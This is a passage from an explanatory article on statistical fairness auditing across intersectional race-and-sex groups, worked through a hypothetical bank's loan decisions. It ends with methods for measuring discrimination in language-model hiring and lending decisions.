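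Bonferroni is valid however the tests are related, but Benjamini–Hochberg is most reliable when they are independent or positively related in certain ways. Neither condition is guaranteed when each group is part of the comparison pool for the others. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), by Cherian and Candès, shows that with large samples Benjamini–Hochberg works for separate groups, and also for overlapping groups if the outcome has two values, such as approved or denied. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses Benjamini–Hochberg with a test that doesn't assume a particular distribution.

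### Borrowing information from other groups

Instead of testing whether a small group's rate is reliable, an analyst can try to estimate it better. Partial pooling moves each measured rate towards the overall rate, and moves the rates of small groups furthest. *MESD* (2026) gives a compact formula, which it applies to the stability of a model's explanations but which works equally well for error rates:

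new estimate = [n / (n + λ)] × group's rate + [λ / (n + λ)] × overall rate.

The constant λ sets how strongly each group's false negative rate is pulled toward the overall rate of 11.2%. With λ = 50, the estimate for Black women is the average of their own rate, 30%, and the overall rate, which gives 20.6%. The estimate for Black men falls from 15% to 13.7%, and the estimates for white men and women stay at about 10%. With λ = 10, the estimate for Black women falls only to 26.9%.

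Estimates pulled towards the overall rate are biased, but they vary so much less from sample to sample that their average error across all groups is usually smaller. They can still be less accurate for a group whose true rate is unusual. The overall rate mostly reflects how the bank treats white applicants, so pulling Black women's rate towards it reduces the gap that the auditor is trying to measure.

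Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, borrow information across groups more selectively. In one of their examples, a set of 5,000 diabetes patients included 620 women over 80, of whom only 6 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups by sex, age and race or ethnicity had fewer than 25 people. Their regression predicts each group's rate from separate terms for each attribute and for combinations of attributes, so the estimate for older Hispanic women also draws on data from other older women and other Hispanic patients. A penalty keeps the terms small unless the data clearly support them. In tests on two public data sets and on partly simulated data, the estimates were considerably more accurate than rates calculated separately for each group, especially for small groups.

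This also has a drawback for audits of race and sex. In the loan example, adding the 5 points by which Black men's rate exceeds white men's to white women's 10% gives an expected rate of 15% for Black women. A regression that penalises the combination term will give an estimate between that 15% and the measured 30%. This pulls the estimate towards the assumption Crenshaw disputed, that figures for race and for sex are enough to work out how Black women fare. Herlihy and colleagues include every combination so that a strong pattern can overcome the penalty, but a group of six people is too small to provide one. The pooled estimate is best used alongside the raw rate and its interval.

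### The small-group dilemma

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that these difficulties are moral as well as statistical. An auditor who weights gaps by group size or leaves small groups out holds the system to a lower standard for those groups. If the auditor uses the size weighting of Kearns and colleagues and allows weighted gaps of up to 0.01, a system can fail every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still pass. But an auditor who treats all measured rates alike judges small groups on almost no evidence. In a group of one, for example, accuracy is either 0% or 100%. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups in an illustration for Europe that includes nationality and ethnic background.

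An auditor who applies a minimum standard to every group, such as the earlier limit of 15% on wrongful refusals, has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist's test, in which the auditor presumes that the system meets the standard until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist's test, in which the auditor presumes that it doesn't. Both tests use the measured rate plus or minus 1.64 standard errors.

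| Group | FNR | Interval | Optimist's test | Pessimist's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 10% | 8.0% to 12.0% | pass | pass |
| **White women** | 10% | 7.8% to 12.2% | pass | pass |
| **Black men** | 15% | 9.1% to 20.9% | pass | fail |
| **Black women** | 30% | 19.4% to 40.6% | fail | fail |

The optimist's test is easier to pass when the auditor has less data. If the auditor had data on only 10 creditworthy Black women and the bank had refused 3, the interval would start at 6% and the bank would pass. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not see it in practice. They trained models on growing shares of 18 data sets, and the level that the optimist's test would accept tended to improve with more data. However, they retrained the model each time, so the extra data could also have improved the model. For an auditor examining a finished system, more data can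 only show how the system already behaves.

The pessimist's test has the opposite problem. Even if the bank refuses only 10% of a group, well within the standard, the auditor needs about 97 creditworthy applicants from that group to show that the bank meets it. The formula also fails for very small groups. If a group has one applicant and the bank approves them, the standard error is zero, so the group can pass the stricter test. A Wilson interval fixes this by requiring at least 16 applicants, even if all of them are approved.

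Most audits look for a statistically significant gap and move on if they don't find one. Ferrara and colleagues go further and define a violation as a gap that their test detects, so the same system can count as fair in a small sample and unfair in a large one. When a test finds no significant gap, it is safer to call the result inconclusive. Wang gives the example of a system that selects 12 of 40 people in one group and 80 of 200 in another. The gap is −10 points, with an interval from −26 to 6, so the data are compatible with no gap and also with a very large one. At the bank, the false negative rate is 5 points higher for Black men than for white women, with an interval from −2.5 to 12.5. That difference isn't significant, but the bank could be refusing creditworthy Black men twice as often as creditworthy white women.

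In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) propose that the auditor first choose the largest acceptable gap, then calculate a lower bound that the true gap exceeds with 95% confidence. A simple version of this bound is about 9 points for the gap in false negative rates between Black women and everyone else. An auditor who tolerates a gap of 5 points can therefore certify a violation, while one who tolerates 10 can say only that a gap exists and may be too large. Tang and colleagues also provide more sensitive tests for early warnings, which miss fewer real violations but raise more false alarms. Having both kinds of test is useful because mistakes have different consequences for a regulator imposing a fine and a bank checking its own system. Setting a tolerance also stops auditors of very large data sets from treating every trivial difference as a violation.

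None of this adds information about a group with too few people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to calculate beforehand how many people they need from each group, allowing for groups of unequal size. Suppose the bank's true false negative rate is 20% for Black women and 10% for white women. With 50 creditworthy Black women and 480 creditworthy white women, a standard test would detect the gap only about 55% of the time. Adding white women would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. For an 80% chance of detection, the auditor would need about 115 creditworthy Black women. The bank could reach that number by combining a little over two years of decisions, provided its rule had not changed during that time.

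## Finding what a gap comes from

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the bank in the loan example approves 62% of white men and 40% of Black women. A smaller share of the Black women would repay, and the bank also refuses a larger share of those who would. Arithmetic can show how much each of these differences adds to the gap. It is harder to establish why the error rates differ, and whether the disadvantage Black women face is greater than the disadvantages of race and sex added together.

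### Base rates and errors

As noted earlier, a group's positive decision rate depends on its base rate, b, and its two error rates. Adding its true positives and false positives, each as a share of the whole group, gives

PDR = b × (1 − FNR) + (1 − b) × FPR.

An auditor can split the 22-point gap by changing one ingredient at a time.

| | Base rate | FNR | FPR | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 60% | 10% | 20% | 62% |
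| **White men's error rates, Black women's base rate** | 50% | 10% | 20% | 55% |
| **Black women's error rates, white men's base rate** | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| **Black women** | 50% | 30% | 10% | 40% |

Changing the base rate first lowers the approval rate from 62% to 55%, and then changing the error rates lowers it to 40%. In this order, base rates account for 7 points of the gap and error rates for 15. In the reverse order, error rates account for 16 points and base rates for 6.

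The results differ because the effect of a base rate depends on how differently the bank treats repayers and non-repayers. If the base rate is 10 points lower, 10 of every 100 applicants are non-repayers instead of repayers. The bank approves 90% of white men who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so this change lowers their approval rate by 10 × 0.70 = 7 points. For Black women, the bank approves 70% of repayers and 10% of non-repayers, so the same change lowers their approval rate by 6 points. For Black men, it approves 85% and 15%, a difference of 70 points, as for white men. The 12-point gap between white and Black men therefore splits into 7 points from the base rate and 5 from the bank's treatment of each group, whichever is changed first.

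In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed averaging the two orders when comparing rates between populations. Doing so here attributes 6.5 points to base rates and 15.5 to errors. Of the 15.5 points, 11 come from refusing more repayers and 4.5 from approving fewer non-repayers.

The split is only arithmetic and does not identify what caused either part. The 6.5 points may still reflect injustice, for instance if lower wages make repayment harder. The 15.5 points do not prove that the bank applies a different rule to Black women, since the same rule can produce different error rates for different groups.

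### Why the criteria conflict

Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of positive decisions that are correct. Of the white men the bank approves, 540 of 620 would repay (87.1%), and of the Black women, 35 of 40 (87.5%). The bank could fairly say that its approvals are about equally reliable for both groups, although it refuses creditworthy Black women three times as often as creditworthy white men.

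Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that equal precision generally rules out equal error rates when base rates differ. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Writing both counts in terms of the error rates and rearranging gives

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

At a precision of 87.1%, FPR = 0.222 × (1 − FNR) for a group with a base rate of 60%, and 0.148 × (1 − FNR) for one with a base rate of 50%. The two groups can therefore have the same FPR and the same FNR only if the bank approves nobody who would repay.

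The formula requires some gap in error rates, but not the particular gap this bank has. If the bank refused only 10% of creditworthy Black women and kept its precision at 87.1%, their false positive rate would be 13.3%. The groups' false negative rates would then be equal, and their false positive rates would be 6.7 points apart. Chouldechova's theorem therefore doesn't justify a 20-point gap in false negative rates.

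*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are truly positive, and likewise for every other score. It is balanced if truly positive people have the same average score in every group, and truly negative people also have the same average score in every group. A calibrated score can be balanced in both ways only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

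A short calculation shows why. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate, so if truly negative people have an average score of x and truly positive people an average of y, then by + (1 − b)x = b, or

y = 1 − x(1 − b)/b.

Suppose a risk score is calibrated in two groups and averages 0.3 among people who don't have the outcome. Its average among people who do have the outcome must then be 0.8 in a group with a base rate of 60% and 0.7 in a group with a base rate of 50%. These two groups can match on both averages only if prediction is perfect, with averages of 0 and 1. Calibration and equality of the two averages also conflict when each is only approximate, and the result applies to both human judges and software.

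*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) also gives the direction of the gaps. Camp assumes that a given score means the same in both groups, that higher scores go with higher outcome rates, and that the higher the score, the more common it is in one group relative to the other. At any cutoff that splits both groups, the group with the higher base rate then has a higher positive decision rate, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. The bank's white men and Black women fit this pattern. Camp also derives minimum sizes for the gaps. With base rates of 60% and 50%, the false negative rates must differ by a factor of at least 1.2 or the false positive rates by a factor of at least 1.25. At the bank, the false negative rates differ by a factor of 3 and the false positive rates by a factor of 2. These minimums set no upper limit, and Camp warns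 against using them to decide how large a gap to expect.

### One cutoff, different error rates

Suppose a bank knows each applicant's probability of repaying and approves everyone whose probability is at least 50%. Two groups of 100 people apply.

| Probability of repaying | Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | approve | 50 | 20 |
| **60%** | approve | 30 | 30 |
| **20%** | refuse | 20 | 50 |

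The bank holds everyone to the same standard, but its error rates differ between the groups. It refuses 4 of the 67 repayers in group A, a false negative rate of 6%, and 10 of the 46 in group B, or 22%. It approves 17 of the 33 people in group A who don't repay, a false positive rate of 52%, and 14 of the 54 in group B, or 26%.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A difference in standards would show among applicants close to the cutoff, but error rates also depend on how many people are far from it. The same problem affects outcome tests, which compare how often decisions turn out well. In the example, 79% of approved applicants in group A repay and 72% in group B, so the bank looks more lenient with group B by an outcome test but stricter by false negative rates. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*,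 developed a test that jointly estimates each group's cutoff and risk distribution. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that outcome tests can mislead in practice.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) conclude that gaps in error rates reveal more about the groups' risk distributions than about the quality of the decisions. They imagine prosecutors who start charging people, disproportionately Black people, with minor drug offences. Courts release these low-risk defendants before trial, which adds many correct releases. This lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants, although the policy has arguably harmed them.

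They also argue that forcing the rates to be equal can hurt everyone. In their model of violent reoffending, based on the COMPAS data, a court detains defendants whose risk is above 25%. Equalising the false positive rates with the least overall harm would mean detaining white defendants above 17% and Black defendants only above 31%. (Their text reverses these two figures.) The court would jail more low-risk white defendants and release more high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often be Black. The strength of this argument depends on whether 25% was the right cutoff and on who would be harmed by the crimes.

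The defence works only if the probabilities use the available information about each person. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants by postal code alone in order to exclude Black applicants. The bank in the table could similarly ignore individual records in group B and give all 100 people the group's average probability, 46%. Its scores would still be calibrated and its cutoff still 50%, but it would refuse the whole group, raising the false negative rate from 22% to 100%. An auditor who checked only calibration and the cutoff would not detect this.

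Different base rates also can't explain the gap between Black women and Black men in the loan example, because half of each group would repay. Under Camp's conditions, groups with equal base rates have equal error rates, but the bank refuses 30% of creditworthy Black women and 15% of creditworthy Black men. It also approves 10% of the Black women who would not repay, compared with 15% of the Black men. A stricter cutoff for Black women or scores that are too low for them would produce this pattern. Less informative scores for Black women could also produce it, if those scores cluster around 50% and the cutoff is above that. The auditor needs the scores to tell these explanations apart. If Black women with a given score repay more often than Black men with the same score, the scores are too low for the women.

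### Who bears the errors

Even if a single cutoff explains a gap, the gap still harms the disadvantaged group. Chouldechova considers a policy under which defendants rated high risk get a long sentence and everyone else gets a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups equals the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the sentences are two years and one year and the gap is 20 percentage points, people who would not reoffend serve an extra 0.2 years on average if they belong to the group with the higher false positive rate.

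Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, traces such gaps to missing information. When data predict repayment imperfectly, the best estimate for each person lies between that person's true ability to repay and the average for similar people. In Reich's model, someone with ability a in a group with mean μ gets an average score of

(1 − γ)μ + γa,

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the data explain. Take two people with an ability of 80, from groups with means of 60 and 50. If γ is 0.6, their expected scores are 72 and 68, and a cutoff of 70 separates them. The lender need not know which group either belongs to, because income and debts already carry the difference in means.

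Reich found this pattern in US census survey data when using assets, debt and income to predict whether people would pay their housing and utility bills. Among those who did pay, the less educated were less likely to count as creditworthy at every cutoff. Reich proposes collecting better data about the disadvantaged group instead of lowering its cutoff. If γ rose to 0.8 for the group with a mean of 50, the expected score in the example would rise from 68 to 74. This seems promising for the bank, since 25% of the Black women it refuses would have repaid, compared with 16% of the white men it refuses.

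Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, ask how large a gap in error rates a difference in base rates can justify. If everyone in one group has a 51% risk of reoffending and everyone in another has 49%, a cutoff of 50% produces false positive rates of 100% and 0%. They consider a 2-point difference in risk too small to justify that gap. Their criterion allows a gap in error rates of up to λ times the difference in average risk, where λ reflects the relative harms of the two kinds of error and of inequality itself. The criterion requires equal error rates when λ is zero and allows almost any gap when λ is very large.

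Menghani and colleagues calculate average risk only among people with the same true label, but the base rates in the loan example can illustrate the idea. The base rates for Black women and white men differ by 10 points, so justifying the 20-point gap in their false negative rates would require a λ of at least 2. No λ would justify the 15-point gap between Black women and Black men. The choice of λ is a value judgement, but the criterion at least requires the auditor to state it.

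### When the true labels are biased

All these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In criminal justice, the recorded outcome is usually an arrest, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and that a tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both places. The police catch 60% of reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second, whether or not the tool flagged them. The records show reoffending rates of 18% and 9%. Because they count uncaught reoffenders as innocent, they also raise the measured false positive rates from 20% to 27.3% and 31.5%. An auditor would conclude that the tool is harsher on the lightly policed neighbourhood, even though it treats both alike.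 A new tool trained on these records would rate people in the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky.

The problem is smaller for some labels than for others. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that US arrests for violent crime roughly match victims' descriptions of offenders, while Black and Hispanic people who commit drug offences are more likely to be arrested than white people who commit them. They consider a missed loan payment a good label because it is the event the lender wants to predict.

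A loan record can still be biased if the bank's own conduct affects repayment. Suppose that 10 of the 50 Black women recorded as non-repayers would have repaid on the terms that white men get, and that the bank refused all 10. Correcting the labels raises Black women's base rate to 60%, the same as white men's, and their false negative rate to 25 / 60 = 42%. Their approval rate is still 40%, but errors now account for the entire 22-point gap. An auditor who doubts the labels can repeat the calculation with several plausible corrections and report how much the share of the gap due to errors changes.

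Camp describes a case in which an audit could lead to the wrong conclusion about who was treated unfairly. A bank holds Black applicants to a much higher standard, so the few it accepts repay unusually often, and Black borrowers look safer in its records. A repayment model tested on those records would then tend to have a higher false negative rate for white borrowers, and the auditor might conclude that they were the ones treated unfairly.

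### Is the gap specific to the combination?

The interaction contrast measures how far Black women's rate departs from what separate effects of race and sex would add up to:

rate for Black women − rate for Black men − rate for white women + rate for white men.

For the bank's false negative rates, this is 30 − 15 − 10 + 10 = 15 percentage points. The rate for Black women is 30%, twice the 15% that separate race and sex effects would predict.

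The contrast also equals the racial gap among women (20 points) minus the racial gap among men (5 points). It doesn't show which group is exceptional. An analyst could equally say that Black men's rate is 15 points lower than expected from the other three groups' rates. The analyst has to look at the four rates as well before saying that the bank treats Black women exceptionally badly.

The contrast combines the sampling noise of four rates, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 7.6 points. Its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 30 points. If the true contrast were 15 points, it would be statistically significant in only about half of audits this size.

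The same contrast for false positive rates is 10 − 15 − 15 + 20 = 0. For approvals it is 40 − 50 − 60 + 62 = −8 points, with an interval from about −21 to 5. Saying that "race and sex interact" at this bank would therefore be too vague, because the evidence for an interaction concerns wrongful refusals.

#### Adding and multiplying

Whether an interaction exists can depend on whether the analyst adds effects or multiplies them. Take these false negative rates:

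| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | 10% | 15% |
| **Black** | 20% | 25% |

Being a woman adds 5 points in both rows, so the interaction contrast is zero. But white women's rate is 1.5 times white men's, and Black men's rate is twice white men's. Multiplying these ratios gives an expected rate of 30% for Black women. Their actual rate is 25%, so on the multiplicative scale they do better than expected from the separate effects.

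The same error rates can suggest that a combination of race and sex protects a group on one scale and harms it on the other. The bar-exam model that Ghosh and colleagues studied had false negative rates of 3.87% for Black women, 6.53% for Black men, 0.38% for white women and 1.49% for white men. Adding the separate effects of race and sex gives an expected rate of 5.42% for Black women, so their measured rate is lower than expected. Multiplying the effects gives 1.67%, and the measured rate is 2.3 times as high.

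The bank's result doesn't depend on whether the effects of race and sex are added or multiplied. White women and white men have the same false negative rate, so the expected rate for Black women is 15% either way. In cases where the choice matters, the additive scale has the advantage that its contrasts convert to numbers of people. At the bank, for example, a contrast of 15 points among 50 creditworthy Black women means that the bank refused 7.5 more of them than separate effects of race and sex would predict.

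A cutoff can also create an interaction that the scores don't contain. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and being Black and being a woman each lower the average by half a standard deviation. If the cutoff excludes 10% of white men, it excludes 21.7% of white women and of Black men, and 38.9% of Black women. The contrast is 5.5 points (38.9 − 21.7 − 21.7 + 10), even though the effects on the scores are additive. A non-zero contrast is therefore weak evidence that anyone designed, or a model learned, a special rule for Black women.

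### Can existing measures detect an interaction?

Kanubala and Valera (2025) tested this in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, using five invented sets of 10,000 loan decisions. Approval depended on finances such as income and savings and on three coefficients for bias.

| Data set | Sex | Race | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No bias** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
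| **One attribute** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Additive** | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Combination only** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Additive and combination** | 1 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera then computed four measures of disparity, including the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest and the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues. The scores were lowest for the data without bias, and rose in order through bias on one attribute, bias on the combination only, additive bias, and additive bias with combination bias. Every measure also rose as they gradually strengthened either the additive bias or the combination bias, so an auditor who saw only the score could not tell which kind of bias had produced it.

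Kanubala and Valera also conclude that the measures respond more strongly to additive bias, but the experiment doesn't establish this. They did not match the biases in size, and the additive coefficients affect three of the four groups, while the combination coefficient affects only Black women. They also rescaled each measure so that its lowest value across the data sets became 0 and its highest became 1, so the near-zero scores for unbiased data partly result from the rescaling.

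The "combination only" data also don't quite fit their own definition of purely intersectional discrimination, which is a non-zero contrast with no overall gap by race or by sex. If a system treats only Black women differently, the averages for all women and for all Black applicants change too. The definition does fit the earlier example with approval rates of 80% and 20%, where the overall gaps cancel and the contrast is −120 points.

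Their main finding can be shown without an experiment, because the range, the standard deviation and the ratio of lowest to highest do not depend on which group has which rate. With the rates 10, 15, 20 and 25% arranged as in the table above, the contrast is zero. Swapping two of them, so that white men's rate is 20% and Black men's is 10%, makes the contrast 25 − 10 − 15 + 20 = 20 points but leaves all three measures unchanged. An auditor who wants to measure interaction therefore has to compute the contrast separately.

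Kanubala and Valera want future measures to isolate the non-additive part, preferably with causal methods that trace how race and sex affect a decision. That would help identify what causes a gap, but it would be a poor replacement for the total gap, which measures how badly a group fares. In the additive example, the system refuses 25% of creditworthy Black women and 10% of creditworthy white men. The contrast is zero, yet Black women are the worst-treated group, and a woman who is refused a loan is no better off if two separate biases caused the refusal. The contrast helps in choosing a remedy. If the effects add up, correcting for race and sex separately may be enough; otherwise, the combination may need its own correction.

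### Kong's objections to parity

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, rejects the idea that equal rates across subgroups amount to intersectional fairness. Kong mainly objects that researchers study combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, when intersectionality is about combinations of oppression, such as racism and sexism. Splitting face-recognition errors by group shows that error rates are highest for darker-skinned women, but not why the training images show mostly white men. Kong attributes that imbalance to the unexamined assumptions of the people who collect images, the lack of diversity among engineers and the weak position of low-paid data workers. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, a critical review of the field.

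Kong also sees a dilemma in the choice of groups. If researchers keep adding attributes, they end up with groups that have few members or none. If they stop at groups large enough for statistics, they choose arbitrarily whom to protect, which is the fault they set out to correct. Researchers also can't compare error rates for people whose category the system doesn't record. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary traveller whose body triggers an alarm at airport scanners whether the operator presses "male" or "female".

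Finally, Kong argues that equal rates can be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, a field with very few Black women. Admitting a third of each group means 10 white men and 1 Black woman, which preserves the imbalance. Kong thinks the program may need to admit two or all three of the women. Kong calls removing statistical bias "weak" fairness and using algorithms to challenge oppression "strong" fairness. For example, a tool that predicts reoffending could be redesigned to direct people to support instead of prison.

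The objection about causes is sound, and it applies to every calculation in this section. The bank's 15-point contrast is a reason to examine its data and rules, but it can't replace that examination. The objection about choosing groups is weaker against an audit that claims to cover only race and sex, though it still applies to people whom those categories omit. The admissions example is an argument against making equal rates a goal, but not against measuring rates. A program that set out to admit more Black women would still need admission rates to check whether it had. Kong's own case about face recognition also starts from error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured by subgroup.

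## Measuring the gaps in language models that decide about people

An employer or lender can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read an application and answer yes or no. The answers fit into the same table of four counts as any other decisions. With a language model, an auditor can also edit the application, for instance by replacing a white man's name with a Black woman's, and ask again.

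### Swap tests and labelled tests

In a swap test, the auditor gives the model several versions of one case that differ only in the stated or implied race and sex. Suppose the bank in the loan example uses a language model to decide on its 2,100 applications. The auditor writes each application in four versions, one for each group, and compares the groups' approval rates. The auditor doesn't need to know who would repay, because all four groups consist of the same applications.

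Every group therefore has the same base rate, 1,230 / 2,100 = 58.6%, and any gap in positive decision rates must come from the error rates:

PDR gap = 0.586 × gap in true positive rates + 0.414 × gap in false positive rates.

Without true labels, the auditor can't separate the gap among repayers from the gap among non-repayers, and the two can cancel. If the model approved the Black women's versions 5 points less often than the white men's among repayers and 7 points more often among non-repayers, the overall approval rates would be almost equal.

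Measuring error rates requires a labelled test, which uses cases with known outcomes, such as past loans, or census records written out as text with the person's income as the answer to predict. A labelled test gives all three rates, but lenders know the outcome only for loans they granted, and a model may have been trained on a public data set such as Adult and memorized the answers.

A swap test isolates the effect of race and sex on a model's output, while a test on real people also picks up differences in their records. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Candidates had reported their own race and gender, so the researchers could also examine combined groups, such as Asian women, when the groups were large enough. Software removed names and contact details before the models scored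 the résumés. Any gap in such a test comes from the rest of the résumé, and swapping names would not reveal it.

An auditor with labelled records can combine the two designs by running each record with the person's actual race and sex, with neither, and with both swapped. Gaps in the run without race and sex come from the other information in the record. Changes between runs show how the model reacts to the stated race and sex.

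### From prompts to a gap

The prompt can state race and sex outright or imply them through a name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a résumé study, uses 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight race-sex groups, from lists based on voter registration and mortgage records. Men and women of the same racial group get the same surname, so it can't create a gap between them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) also uses names, in 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair have the same credit score, income and loan size, but one has a Black-associated name and the other a white-associated name. Names are imperfect signals because they may also suggest age or social class.

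The auditor then has to turn the model's output into a rate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. At a temperature of zero, it picks the most probable word. If "yes" has a probability of 95% for a white man and 60% for a Black woman, both get a yes at temperature zero, and the gap in decisions disappears. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, a trivial difference produces opposite decisions. Probabilities therefore reveal a problem earlier, but the gap applicants experience depends on the settings in use.

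If the provider doesn't reveal a model's answer probabilities, an auditor can estimate them by asking the same question many times. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) asked six models 448 questions, 20 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, Gemma-3 gave its most frequent answer to a question 99.7% of the time, and Llama-3 only 73.4%. If a model gives its usual answer 73% of the time and one alternative otherwise, two identical prompts get different answers in 39% of cases. An auditor who asked each version of a question only once could mistake this random variation for an effect of the race or sex swap. Repeating a question makes the estimate for that applicant more precise, but it doesn't show how the model treats other applicants.

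The analysis should keep the versions of a case together. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite invented candidates to a phone interview. They used 6,006 real job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, identical except for a Black-associated or white-associated name. Only pairs with two different decisions contribute to the gap. If b pairs favour the white name, c favour the Black name and n is the number of pairs,

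gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

Gemma-4-31B favoured the Black name in 354 of 24,024 pairs (c) and the other name in 193 (b), a gap of 0.67 points with a standard error of 0.10. Treating the two sets of candidates as separate samples would raise the standard error to 0.46, and the gap would not be significant. Gao and colleagues test whether b and c differ by more than chance with McNemar's test, which compares (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), here 46.8, with 3.84 at the 5% level. They also resample whole postings for their confidence intervals, because four pairs share each posting.

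Changing candidates' names can change many decisions even when the gap between races is small. GPT-oss-120b made different decisions in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7% of the total, but these split almost evenly between the races and left a gap of only 0.16 points. It is therefore worth publishing b and c as well as the gap.

### Refusals and "cannot tell" answers

A language model may also decline to decide. Suppose a model considers 100 applications in two versions:

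| Version | Yes | No | No answer | PDR if non-answers are dropped | PDR if non-answers count as no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| **Black women** | 50 | 30 | 20 | 62.5% | 50% |

The model appears to favor Black women if the non-answers are dropped, but appears neutral if they are counted as refusals. If a member of staff decides the 20 unanswered cases, the final approval rate for Black women could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. It is safest to report the shares approved, refused and unanswered for each group, and to say what happens to unanswered cases in practice.

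Error rates also need to account for cases where the model gives no answer. A creditworthy applicant can be approved, refused or left without an answer, so the false negative rate and the true positive rate no longer add up to 100%. A model could lower its false negative rate for Black women just by leaving more of them without an answer.

Researchers often remove refusals and other non-answers before measuring gaps. Gao and colleagues exclude outputs that contain neither "yes" nor "no". Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 3%, "no" has 1%, and some kind of refusal has the other 96%, the result is 75%, which looks like a likely approval. Tamkin and colleagues checked that "yes" and "no" together averaged more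 than 99%, so the division hardly affects their results, but it could greatly distort results for a model that often declines.

### An early test on Claude 2.0

Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, on hypothetical decisions that ranged from loans and parole to organ transplants and going on a date. They had a language model propose 96 decision topics and write a question for each, with blanks for age, race and gender. They removed unsuitable questions and kept 70, and "yes" was the desirable answer for the person in each one. Nine ages, three genders and five racial categories gave 135 profiles per question, or 9,450 prompts. In a second version, a name implied race and gender.

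The reference person was a 60-year-old white man. The researchers chose "white" and "male" as historically privileged categories, but 60 only for statistical convenience. Their discrimination score is the log odds of "yes" for another person minus the log odds for the reference person, where the log odds are ln[p / (1 − p)] and p is the probability of "yes". A score of +1 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. The score therefore can't be read as a gap in positive decision rates. If a model always chose the more likely word, a rise from 95% to 98% would not change any decision.

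Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and the other racial groups over white people. It disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt gave a name. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to consider how to avoid discrimination before deciding, substantially reduced the gaps in both directions.

The regression has separate terms for race and gender but no term for their combination. It therefore calculates the score for Black women by adding the score for "Black" to the score for "female", and it could not have detected a penalty that applied only to Black men. The prompts covered every combination of race and gender, so the data could be used to check for such a penalty.

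### Résumé scores by race and sex together

A penalty of that kind appeared in An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Education, experience and skills varied at random, as did the names. These are the differences from white men:

| Group | Score | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
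|---|---|---|
| **Black women** | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| **White women** | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| **Black men** | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

About 35% of all candidates scored 80 or more, and the rates for the four groups differ by at most 3.1 points, so the lowest impact ratio is about 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold.

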